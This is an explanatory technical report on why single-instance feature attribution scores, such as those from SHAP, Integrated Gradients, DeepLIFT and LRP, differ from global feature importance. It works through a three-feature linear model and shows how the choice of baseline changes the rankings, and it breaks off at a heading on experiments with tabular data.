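# Why local feature relevance does not rank features by global importance: the case of linear models with large coefficients

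## Coefficients, local relevance and global importance in a linear model

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's prediction by giving each input variable, or feature, a score for its part in that prediction. The scores apply only to that prediction, so a feature can rank last for one patient and still do more than any other to move the model's predictions across all patients. Analysts usually sort the scores by size and plot them as a bar chart, which is easily misread as a list of the features that matter most to the model overall. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) illustrates the problem with a linear model, where a variable with a high coefficient can receive a relevance close to zero. Rankings from single cases therefore cannot show whether one feature is more important to the model than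 another.

People build general beliefs about a model from single-case scores. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed lay users a table of sixteen loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how far each feature had raised or lowered that risk. The scores came from SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values from game theory. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online. They explored the table, rated their own understanding of the model and then answered eight questions about its output for other requests. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. The model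 was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and lets features interact, so its complexity may explain some of the errors. The questions also tested predictions, and asking participants to rank the features would have been a closer test of their beliefs about global importance.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) come closer to the question of ranking in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They gave 200 participants explanations of two transparent models of disease risk. One explanation plotted how a person's prediction would change as two of seven biomarkers varied. Participants read the plot correctly 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked whether the two plotted biomarkers were the most influential of the seven for that person. This cannot be inferred from the plot, but participants recognised that in fewer than 39 per cent of their answers. Most participants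 seem to have assumed that the plotted biomarkers were the most influential.

### Terms

An instance is one input to a model, such as a patient, a house or an image. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient and written β, and adds up the products and a constant called the intercept. A feature's coefficient is the change in the output when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, so it is the model's slope in that feature.

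Local relevance, or attribution, is the score a method gives a feature for its part in one prediction. Such a score needs a reference input, called the baseline, because "this feature added 12" only makes sense if it added 12 to something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list an all-zeros input and the population mean among common baselines. *VARSHAP* (2025) likewise describes SHAP scores as contributions to shifting the output from a baseline to its current value.

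Many attribution methods aim for completeness, the property that the relevance scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness requires a baseline. If a model always outputs 7, no feature affects the output, so every feature should score zero, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 7.

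Global importance is a score for how much a feature matters to a model over a population, under a stated meaning of "matters". *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) separates local from global importance in its notation, with one function for a feature's importance to a single instance and another for its importance across the whole sample space. The meaning must be stated because a model can have a different top feature depending on whether "matters" means that the output reacts strongly to the feature, that the feature accounts for much of the spread in the outputs, or that the model's errors grow without it.

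### One instance, three orders

Consider a model with three features:

f(x) = 50 + 10·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3

In the population, the features are independent and normally distributed, with means 0, 20 and 0 and standard deviations 1, 1 and 5. So x1 stays near zero, x2 rarely leaves the range from 17 to 23, and x3 varies widely. The instance to explain is x = (0.1, 20, 4), and its prediction is 50 + 1 + 40 + 12 = 103.

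| Feature | Value | Mean | Slope (β) | Relevance, zero baseline | Relevance, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| x3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum | | | | 53 | 13 |

The slopes come from the formula and are the same for every instance. With a zero baseline, a feature's relevance is its slope times its value, βx, which is called gradient×input. With a mean baseline, it is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Koenen and Wright give the same expression, βx minus β times the mean, for the Shapley value in a linear model, so the mean-baseline relevances are also the SHAP values when the features are independent.

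Both sets of relevances pass the completeness check. With every feature at zero, the output is 50, and 103 − 50 = 53, the sum of 1, 40 and 12. With every feature at its mean, the output is 50 + 2·20 = 90, and 103 − 90 = 13, the sum of 1, 0 and 12. The slopes add up to 15, which matches neither difference. Slopes are rates, in units of output per unit of feature, while relevances are amounts of output. For this reason, Koenen and Wright treat plain gradients as measures of the output's sensitivity, not of a feature's local effect.

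Ranking the features by slope gives the order x1, x3, x2. Ranking them by relevance gives x2, x3, x1 with a zero baseline and x3, x1, x2 with a mean baseline, so each feature comes first in one of the three rankings. Although x1 has by far the largest coefficient, it contributes only 1 of the 53 points between the output at zero and the prediction, because its value of 0.1 happens to be close to the baseline. Analysts who saw only the coefficients or only the zero-baseline chart would therefore disagree about which feature ranks last, even if their arithmetic was correct.

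### Why the test case is linear

Disagreement of this kind is hard to interpret in a complicated model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation may be this low because the methods approximate the model badly, use too few samples, or measure different things.

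A linear model rules out the first two possible causes. It is just a summation, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) put it in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, so anyone can work out the full effect of changing or removing one or more features. In the example, raising x1 by one unit raises the prediction from 103 to 113, which we can calculate without running the model again. With a deep neural network, each change to the input requires a new pass through the network, and even then the analyst sees only the outputs before and after. Xuan and colleagues chose transparent models for their experiment for a similar reason. The explanations were certain to be faithful to the models, so a faulty explanation could not cause a participant's misunderstanding.

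There is a more practical reason as well. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), little work exists on which quantities the popular local methods actually compute, except for linear and additive models. In the linear case the quantity is known, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that there is hardly any freedom in it. They start from three common requirements:

- The attribution of a sum of models equals the sum of their attributions (linearity).
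- A feature that never affects the output scores zero (sensitivity).
- The scores satisfy completeness for a chosen baseline.

To apply the three requirements to the example, we split the model into four pieces: the constant 50, 10·x1, 2·x2 and 3·x3. The constant depends on no feature, so it adds nothing to any score. The piece 10·x1 depends only on x1, so x2 and x3 get nothing from it and, by completeness, x1 gets the whole difference between 10·x1 at the instance and 10·x1 at the baseline. The other two pieces work the same way. Any method that meets the three requirements must therefore give each feature a score equal to its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. This result is exact for a linear model, but a curved model adds a remainder, and the bound on that remainder grows with the curvature.

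The analyst has to choose the baseline, because no calculation can supply it. Moving the baseline from zero to the mean changes the contribution of x2 from 40 points to 0, even though the model and the instance stay the same. This small example illustrates Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Koenen and Wright suspect that the choice of baseline also explains most of the disagreement among methods for neural networks.

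### Deriving β and βx from the same principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive both the coefficient β and the product βx from a single construction, which keeps linearity but drops completeness and sensitivity. This is a reason to doubt that one of these two scores is the proper attribution for a linear model and the other a makeshift substitute.

The construction begins with functions that equal 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside it. For each feature, the analyst chooses a measure, which assigns a weight to every region, and the feature's attribution for a box function is the weight of the box. Sums of box functions can approximate any continuous model as closely as one likes. Given that attribution is linear and that models with nearly identical outputs receive nearly identical attributions, the chosen weights determine the attribution for the full model. This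 attribution is the integral of the model's output over the input space, using the chosen weights.

For a linear model without an intercept, one choice of weights produces the coefficient. Hold every other feature at zero, spread the weight evenly over the values of the chosen feature from 0 to 1, and double it. For x1 in the example, with the constant 50 left out, the integral is

∫₀¹ 2 · 10y dy = 10

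To get the relevance, we instead put all the weight on the single point where the chosen feature has the instance's value and every other feature is zero. The integral is then the output at that point, which is 10 · 0.1 = 1 for x1, 2 · 20 = 40 for x2 and 3 · 4 = 12 for x3.

So β and βx differ only in the weights used to compute them. The weights for β do not depend on the instance, so β is the same for every input, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore call it a global attribution. βx is local because its weights change with the instance. Neither is a rough estimate of the other, and collecting more data would not make them converge.

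The derivation has limits that matter for ranking. It covers only models without an intercept. If the constant 50 were kept, the same weights would add 100 to every coefficient and 50 to every relevance. Subtracting the constant first means measuring everything relative to the output when all inputs are zero. The formal results also assume inputs between 0 and 1, and the even weighting over that interval does not depend on how the features are distributed. In the example, x2 almost never falls between 0 and 1, and x3 ranges far beyond that interval.

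β is therefore "global" only in the sense that it holds for every instance. It carries no information about the population, and a ranking by β shows only how strongly the output reacts to one more unit of each feature. The paper's appendix also describes a competing convention from the statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, under which a global score for a linear model should equal the squared coefficient. In the example, these scores are 100, 4 and 9, which give the same order as the slopes and do not reflect the spread of x3 either.

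### Who needs which score

A global ranking helps people make decisions that cover the whole population. A hospital that wants to stop collecting some measurements has to know which features the model can do without (feature selection). An auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Neither can learn this from the scores for a single prediction. If the hospital dropped x1 because it scored 1 out of 53 for one patient who happened to have an average x1 value, it would discard the feature with the largest effect on the output per unit.

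Scientists who use a model to learn what drives an outcome also need a global ranking, but even a sound ranking is not enough to identify causes. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution. Interpreting the scores causally requires further assumptions about how the data were generated, which studies rarely state.

A person affected by a single decision needs local relevance. Xuan and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a source of a right to such explanations in automated decision-making. Suppose the instance in the example is a loan applicant and the output is a risk score. Telling the applicant that x1 has the largest coefficient would be accurate but nearly useless. The applicant's score is 13 points higher than an average applicant's, and x3 accounts for 12 of those points, while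 x1 accounts for only one.

People also read too much into global importance. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues included a global importance chart, which showed the absolute values of the coefficients for one of the two models, a logistic regression. The researchers asked whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not tell from the chart, because an absolute value hides the sign. Again, they recognised this in fewer than 39 per cent of answers, and those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

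## How a feature with a large coefficient can receive almost no local relevance

In a linear model, the common attribution methods all give a feature the relevance β(x − x′), where β is the feature's coefficient, x is its value in the instance and x′ is its value in the baseline. If the two values are the same, the relevance is zero, whether the coefficient is 10 or 10,000. Switching between these methods does not avoid the problem, because they all give the same result despite calculating it very differently.

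### Five methods and one formula

For a linear model, gradient×input simply multiplies each feature's coefficient by its value, giving βx. This formula contains no baseline, but *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the method implicitly uses a reference input of all zeros. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners regularly inspect the same product when they debug the predictions of linear models.

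Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a model's output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show how much single pixels contribute to an image classifier's decision. Its basic rule divides the prediction among the inputs in proportion to their shares of the sum that produced it. In the example, the prediction of 103 is the sum of 50, 1, 40 and 12. The share of x1 is 1/103, so its relevance is 103 · 1/103 = 1. The total cancels for every feature, so each feature's relevance is βx, while the intercept keeps its 50. Here too the implicit baseline is zero. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalisation of the product βx to models with many layers.

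DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the model's output on the actual input with its output on a reference input chosen by the analyst. In a linear model, if a feature with coefficient β has value x in the actual input and x′ in the reference, the difference changes the output by β(x − x′), and DeepLIFT assigns the feature that amount. The intercept is part of both outputs, so it cancels.

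Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the instance and multiplies the average by the distance:

(x − x′) · ∫₀¹ [slope at baseline + α · (instance − baseline)] dα

A linear model has slope β at every point on that line, so the average slope is β and the result is again β(x − x′). As with DeepLIFT, the analyst chooses the baseline.

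SHAP uses averages over the population. Suppose an analyst reveals the instance's features one at a time and uses the mean for each feature still hidden. Revealing x3 replaces 3 · 0 with 3 · 4 and raises the output by 12, whatever the order. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders, so it is 12 for x3 and β(x − μ) in general, where μ is the feature's mean. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves this formula for independent features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind SHAP, gives the same formula but lists the intercept as the starting value. The scores add up to the prediction only if they start from the average output, which is 90 in the example, rather than from the intercept, which is 50.

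| Method | Baseline | Relevance in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | Zero, implicit | βx |
| LRP, basic rule | Zero, implicit | βx |
| DeepLIFT | Chosen by the analyst | β(x − x′) |
| Integrated Gradients | Chosen by the analyst | β(x − x′) |
| SHAP, independent features | Population mean | β(x − μ) |

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves that with a zero baseline the first four methods in the table agree on any linear model. They also agree with occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how far the output falls. In the example, setting x1 to zero lowers the prediction by 1, from 103 to 102. The same holds for groups of features. Setting x1 and x3 to zero together lowers the prediction by 13, to 90, which equals the sum of their relevances, 1 and 12. The paper also shows that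 the methods have this property for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In a linear model, then, a feature's relevance is how far the output falls when that feature is reset to its baseline value.

### How often one instance misleads

Koenen and Wright ask whether local relevance scores can also measure a feature's importance. In their example model, a normally distributed variable has a high coefficient, but its relevance can vanish in instances where its value is close to zero. They therefore call rankings within a single instance "not suitable for answering whether one feature is more important than another". They do not estimate how often such a ranking misleads, but the example model allows an exact calculation.

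The relevance of x1 is 10·x1, so its size is below 1 whenever x1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 8 per cent of the time. In those instances, the feature with the largest coefficient moves the prediction by less than one point, although the predictions have a standard deviation of about 18. A larger coefficient would narrow this range but not eliminate it. With a coefficient of 1,000, the relevance of x1 would be below 1 in size in only 0.08 per cent of instances, but its standard deviation would also be a hundred times as large. Whatever the coefficient, the size of x1's relevance is less than a tenth of its standard deviation in about 8 per cent of instances.

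A ranking can be wrong even when every score is well above zero, because a feature's relevance only has to fall below that of a less important feature. A simple formula gives the probability of this. The derivation below is original.

Let A and B be the relevances of two features in a random instance, assumed to be independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations s1 and s2, where s1 is greater than s2. A is usually larger in absolute value. To find how often B is larger, we can divide each relevance by its standard deviation, which gives two independent standard normal variables, U = A/s1 and V = B/s2. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the chance that it falls in a given wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π.

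B is larger than A in size when s2·|V| > s1·|U|, which is the same as |U|/|V| < s2/s1. Points that satisfy this condition lie within an angle of arctan(s2/s1) on either side of the vertical axis, both above and below the origin. That makes four equal wedges, so

P(|B| > |A|) = 4 · arctan(s2/s1) / 2π = (2/π) · arctan(s2/s1)

With a mean baseline, the relevances in the example model meet the assumptions. Their spreads are 10 for x1, 2 for x2 and 15 for x3.

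| Larger spread | Smaller spread | Chance that one instance shows the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| x3 (15) | x1 (10) | 37% |
| x1 (10) | x2 (2) | 13% |
| x3 (15) | x2 (2) | 8% |

Feature x1 therefore ranks above x3 in more than one instance in three. Extending the geometry to three dimensions shows that all three features rank in the order of their spreads in only 51 per cent of instances. The chance that two features are reversed falls roughly in proportion to the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, so when one spread is ten times the other, 6 per cent of instances still show the reverse order. Correlated features, other distributions or a baseline away from the mean would change these figures.

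A feature can also rank far higher than its coefficient would suggest. In the example, x2 has the smallest coefficient, 2, but the largest zero-baseline relevance, 40, because its value of 20 is far from zero. The value of x2 is close to 20 throughout the population, so x2 has the largest zero-baseline relevance in about 99 per cent of instances. An analyst who checked a few more charts would therefore become more confident in the ranking.

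Ancona and colleagues give a similar example with money. Their linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments. The investor has $100,000 in the first, which returns $1.05 per dollar, and $1,000 in the second, which returns $10 per dollar. The investments therefore contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital. (The paper prints the smaller contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) An investor deciding where to put another dollar should compare the slopes and choose the second investment. Explaining where the $115,000 came from requires the contributions, and the first investment contributes more despite its smaller slope. Ancona and colleagues call the contributions "global" attributions and the slopes "local" ones, since a slope describes only small changes around the input. This report uses the two words in nearly the opposite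 way, so readers who compare papers should check how each one defines them.

### What a zero score implies

With a mean baseline, x2 scores exactly 0 in the example instance, even though raising x2 by one unit would raise the prediction from 103 to 105. A reader could easily conclude from the score, wrongly, that the model does not use x2.

If a model ignores a feature, the feature scores zero, but the reverse does not hold. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, state the first part as a lemma about Integrated Gradients: if the output does not depend on a feature anywhere along the path from the baseline to the instance, the feature's attribution is zero. This follows because the slope in that feature is zero along the whole path, and so is its average. They add that the converse fails because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. For example, take f(x)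 = x², with a baseline of −1 and an instance of 1. The slope rises from −2 to 2 and averages zero, so x receives no attribution even though the output depends on it.

A linear model cannot produce this kind of cancellation, because its slope never changes. A feature with a nonzero coefficient can score zero only if its value equals the baseline value, which anyone with both numbers can check. A second instance can provide another check, because a feature that scores zero at two different values against the same baseline must have a coefficient of zero.

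Raskutti and colleagues use "null importance" for a precise statement of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. When the subject is the model's own function, they distinguish three such statements:

- The output does not depend on the feature anywhere.
- The output does not depend on the feature in some neighbourhood of the instance.
- The slope in the feature is zero at the instance itself.

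These tests of irrelevance can give different results in a nonlinear model, but in a linear model a feature passes each of them exactly when β = 0. Since x2 has a nonzero coefficient, it fails even the weakest test at the instance where its relevance is zero. The model is still sensitive to x2 for this person, and the relevance is zero only because the person's value of x2 equals the baseline.

When features are correlated, a nonzero score may not mean that the model uses the feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, and its scores in a linear model are still β(x − μ). The observational version fills them in based on the known ones, and the formula no longer holds. Suppose x1 had a coefficient of 0 and a correlation of 0.5 with x3. Learning that x1 = 1 would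 then raise the expected value of x3 by 2.5 and the expected output by 7.5. If the analyst already knew x3, learning x1 would add nothing. SHAP gives these two orders equal weight, so x1 would score 3.75 even though the model does not use it. An analyst who wants every unused feature to score zero therefore needs the interventional version.

### When the model is not known to be linear

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria mattered in clinical trials. They took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and prove that such conclusions are not guaranteed to hold in general.

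In this setting, a user sees the attribution for one instance and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour nearby, such as whether the output is flat in a feature or rises with it. The sensitivity of the user's decision rule is its rate of correct answers when one description is true, and its specificity is the rate when the other is true, both measured on the least favourable models. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both. The main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and scores each feature separately when a model has no interactions, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For these methods, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone has a better guarantee than guessing.

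For any behaviour near the instance and any attribution score, the proof constructs a model in the class that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the instance and changes elsewhere to produce the chosen score. This is possible because completeness makes the scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the instance. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with curves that are identical within 0.2 of the instance but have SHAP values of 0 and 1.

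The construction needs a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the instance and another way further off, such as neural networks of moderate size. Linear models are not flexible enough, since fixing the slope in one place fixes it everywhere, and Bilodeau and colleagues explicitly exempt them. The theorems limit what a user can infer from the scores about the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that the result proves no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is not quite accurate, since SHAP satisfies both completeness and the separate scoring of features.

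In a model known to be linear, the user can recover the coefficient by division:

β = relevance / (x − x′)

For x1 this gives 1/0.1 = 10, and for x3 it gives 12/4 = 3. For x2 it gives 0/0 with a mean baseline, which could be any number, and 40/20 = 2 with a zero baseline. DeepLIFT, designed by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses this quotient, called a multiplier, to pass scores back through the layers of a network. When the distance is zero, the method substitutes the weight itself, divided equally between the positive and negative parts of the output difference.

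The division also requires each feature's distance from its baseline, which a bar chart of relevances usually leaves out. Rounding can make the result wrong too. If x1 were 0.004, its relevance would be 0.04, which a chart with one decimal place would show as 0.0. Dividing 0.0 by 0.004 would give a coefficient of 0 instead of 10.

Because the theorems concern worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to judge in which direction a change to a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The problem also occurs in very small models. For the one-feature models f(x) =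 axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that, for a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

### Whether the score is at fault

Koenen and Wright regard the vanishing relevance as intended behavior, because attribution methods were developed to measure a local effect relative to a baseline. The linear example supports this view. If we replace the x2 value with the population mean, the prediction stays at 103, because the value was already at the mean. A positive score for x2 would credit it with a difference that does not exist. It would also make the scores add up to more than the 13 points between the average output and the prediction, since x1 and x3 already explain all 13.

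Sundararajan and colleagues justify baselines by noting that people who assign blame compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. On this view, a feature at its baseline value is an absent cause and should score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues go further and argue that plain gradients are the weaker method, because they have no reference and describe the output only at one specific input.

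The amount a feature contributed to one prediction does not measure its importance to the model. Suppose two applicants differ only in x1, which is 0.1 for the first and 2 for the second. The relevance of x1 is 1 for the first applicant and 20 for the second, but its importance to the model is the same in both cases because the model has not changed.

The low score is defensible, but sorting the scores by size and titling the chart "feature importance" invites readers to mistake local relevance for global importance. Koenen and Wright see a more modest use for ranked relevances, which is to judge whether a feature is important at all. They test this use in simulations with neural networks, where they expect a good method to give unimportant features little or no relevance and crucial features higher relevance across the dataset. A chart of a single instance may not show even whether a feature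 is important at all. With a mean baseline, x2 gets the same score in the example instance as a feature that the model never uses.

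## Choosing the baseline

The zero-baseline relevance of 40 for x2 depends on where the scale of x2 starts. Suppose x2 is a room temperature in degrees Celsius, and an engineer decides to record it as the difference from 20 degrees instead. Subtracting 20 from every value would lower every prediction by 2 · 20 = 40, so the engineer raises the intercept from 50 to 90 to compensate:

f(x) = 90 + 10·x1 + 2·(x2 − 20) + 3·x3

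This is the same model, and its prediction for the instance is still 90 + 1 + 0 + 12 = 103. But the recorded value of the second feature is now 0, so its zero-baseline relevance is 2 · 0 = 0. The feature has dropped from first place to last, although neither the room nor any prediction has changed.

### A shift test

Anyone with a linear model can check whether a ranking depends on the coding in this way:

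1. Choose a feature with coefficient β and add a constant c to its value in every instance.
2. Subtract βc from the intercept.
3. Check that every prediction is the same as before.
4. Recompute the relevances and compare the two rankings.

Adding a constant c to a feature with coefficient β changes its relevance by βc if the baseline is zero, but not if the baseline is the mean, because the mean also moves by c. Since c can be any number, a zero baseline can give any feature with a nonzero coefficient any relevance. For example, adding 3.9 to x1 and lowering the intercept from 50 to 11 gives x1 a relevance of 10 · 4 = 40. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect its relevance. Recording x3 in hundredths would change its value to 400 and its coefficient to 0.03, but the product would still be 12.

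Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on neural networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Their first network read pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted only the intercepts in the first layer, so that the two networks gave the same output for every image and were both right 98.3 per cent of the time. The plain gradients were also identical, but gradient×input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produced different explanations for the two networks. The researchers also designed a shift, based on a hand-drawn cat, to make a picture of their choice appear in the gradient×input scores for a digit.

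Integrated Gradients passed the first test, which lowered every pixel value by 1, when the baseline was a black image. Black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, so it also fell by 1. The black baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and the pattern appeared in the explanation. The checkerboard shifted pixels by different amounts, which a single minimum could not match. A baseline using each pixel's own mean would have matched them, because each mean shifts by the same amount as its pixel.

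Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts, a requirement they call input invariance. For methods with an adjustable baseline, however, the mistake is arguably the analyst's. Someone who wants to compare an image with black would need to set the baseline to 0 in the first coding and −1 in the second, and Integrated Gradients would then give the same result for both. This correction is not available for gradient×input or the basic form of LRP, where zero is built in. The argument also applies only if the analyst had a real state in mind, such as a black image, and did not simply accept zero as the default.

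### Recoding a category

For a category such as gender, the zero is usually an arbitrary label. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show the consequences using a linear model of height, weight and gender. The person in their example is 70 inches tall and weighs 135 pounds, and the coefficients for height and weight are 2 and −1. They compare two codings of gender that differ only in which gender is labelled 1. The figures are also in Chen's doctoral thesis of the same title (2022).

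| | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | 10 |
| Coefficient of gender | 10 | −10 |
| This person's value | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance of gender, zero baseline | 0 | −10 |
| Relevance of gender, mean baseline (0.5) | −5 | −5 |

An analyst would report that this person's gender had no effect on the prediction under the first coding, but lowered it by 10 under the second. (The caption and the main text disagree about whether the person is a man or a woman, but the arithmetic is the same.) Each score is correct for its own comparison, because the baseline has the same gender as the person in the first coding and the other gender in the second. The coefficient has a size of 10 in both, so an auditor looking for gender bias could miss it entirely because of how someone coded the column.

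The mean baseline has the advantage of giving −5 under both codings, but Chen and colleagues point out that a gender of 0.5 never occurs in the data. The problem is worse for categories with more than two values and no natural order. If 0, 1 and 2 stand for three towns, their average does not describe a place. The zero baseline also describes an impossible person in this example, with a height of 0 inches and a weight of 0 pounds.

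### Two equal features with unequal scores

A baseline can also make two equally important features score differently. Koenen and Wright simulated an outcome Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4, plus random noise. X1 and X2 were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but X1 had a mean of 0 and X2 a mean of 2. X3 was spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X4 was 1 in 40 per cent of instances and 0 in the rest. They trained a neural network on 2,000 instances and compared the scores for 1,000 others. With a zero baseline, the scores for X2 centred on about 2. A mean baseline lowered these scores, along with those for X3 and X4.

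For a model that fits the formula perfectly, we can calculate the average score of each feature directly:

| Feature | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Average over the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| X4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

X1 and X2 have the same coefficient and the same spread, so neither matters more to the model. But X2 gets the larger score in about 86 per cent of instances with a zero baseline, and in half of them with a mean baseline. Koenen and Wright regard both sets of scores as valid, since the zero baseline measures the whole contribution of X2 and the mean baseline measures its difference from a typical contribution. They also warn that an analyst could choose the baseline to make a favoured feature look important.

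### Zero, mean or the whole distribution

An analyst can use a single baseline or average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data.

| Baseline | Relevance compares the instance with | Main advantage | A feature in a linear model scores zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | An input of all zeros | Needs no data, and suits features where 0 means absence | 0 |
| Mean | An average input | Shifts and relabelling do not affect it | The mean |
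| Distribution | Many real cases, averaged | Avoids comparison with an input that cannot occur | The mean |

Zero is sometimes a meaningful value rather than an accident of coding. If a feature counts the cigarettes a person smokes per day, a zero baseline gives a non-smoker a relevance of 0, as most readers would expect. A mean baseline would give the non-smoker a negative score for smoking less than average. Both scores are correct, but the zero baseline is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how much smoking has added to a patient's risk.

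Chen and colleagues favour averaging over a distribution because it avoids having to pick one baseline. In a linear model, however, this does not remove the point at which a feature scores zero. With n baselines x′₁ to x′ₙ, the average relevance is

(1/n) · Σ β(x − x′ₖ) = β · (x − average of the x′ₖ)

Averaging relevance over several baselines gives the same score as using their mean as the baseline, because the positive and negative differences cancel. For x2, baselines of 19 and 21 give relevances of 2 and −2, which average to 0.

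Averaging over a random sample of baselines also adds error. The standard error of the score is |β|σ/√n, where σ is the feature's standard deviation and n is the number of baselines. With 100 baselines, this is 10/10 = 1 for x1, as large as the score itself. For a linear model, the mean of all the available data is therefore a better baseline.

Comparing with the mean and comparing with the distribution give different scores when the model is curved. In Koenen and Wright's formula, the mean of X3 is 0.5 and the average of X3² is 1. An instance with X3 = 0.5 scores 0 against the mean but 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 against the distribution. The distribution score is zero when X3 is −1 or 1, even though the output is sensitive to X3 at those values.

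The analyst must also choose which population to compare against. Chen and colleagues give the example of an older man's risk of death, which an analyst could compare with the risk of other older men instead of the whole population. In the running example, comparing the instance only with people whose x1 averages 2 would change the relevance of x1 from 1 to 10 · (0.1 − 2) = −19.

To keep the differences from cancelling, an analyst can ignore their signs and average their sizes. For a normally distributed feature whose value is exactly at the mean, this gives

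|β| · σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 · |β|σ

The lowest possible score for x1 is about 8. In the example instance, the scores become 8.0 for x1, 1.6 for x2 and 15.6 for x3, so x2 no longer looks like a feature the model doesn't use.

Averaging the sizes prevents a large coefficient from disappearing from the scores, but the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They also add up to 25.2, not to the 13 points between the prediction and the average output. And they still depend on the instance, so one person's scores are not a global ranking. If x1 were 2 and x3 were 0, x1 would score 20.2 and x3 only 12.0, although the contribution of x3 varies more across the population.

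### Black pixels

Images usually code black as 0, so a zero baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested this baseline for Integrated Gradients. A black pixel can carry information, although it seems natural to think of black as the absence of a signal. Suppose a linear classifier gives one pixel a coefficient of −10, so that the output is higher when the pixel is dark. If the pixel is black, its relevance is −10 · 0 = 0 against a black baseline and −10 · (0 − 1) = 10 against a white one. A black baseline would therefore assign zero relevance to a cat's black fur, even if the classifier used the fur to recognise the cat.

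Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) accepts that a black pixel may count as missing information, but says that a zero baseline would make the scores meaningless for a category coded 0, 1, 2 or 3. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. The fur example supports them wherever dark areas matter, but their alternatives have the same weakness elsewhere. Chen and colleagues note that an average image gives too little credit to regions that resemble the average. A blurred image gives too little credit to areas of even colour, because blurring leaves them unchanged.

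Scoring each feature against two baselines is a simple safeguard against overlooking one that the model uses. In a linear model, a pixel's scores against black and white differ by exactly its coefficient, so they cannot both be zero unless the model ignores the pixel. The same check works on tabular data, where x2 scores 0 against its mean but 40 against zero.

### Experiments on tabular data

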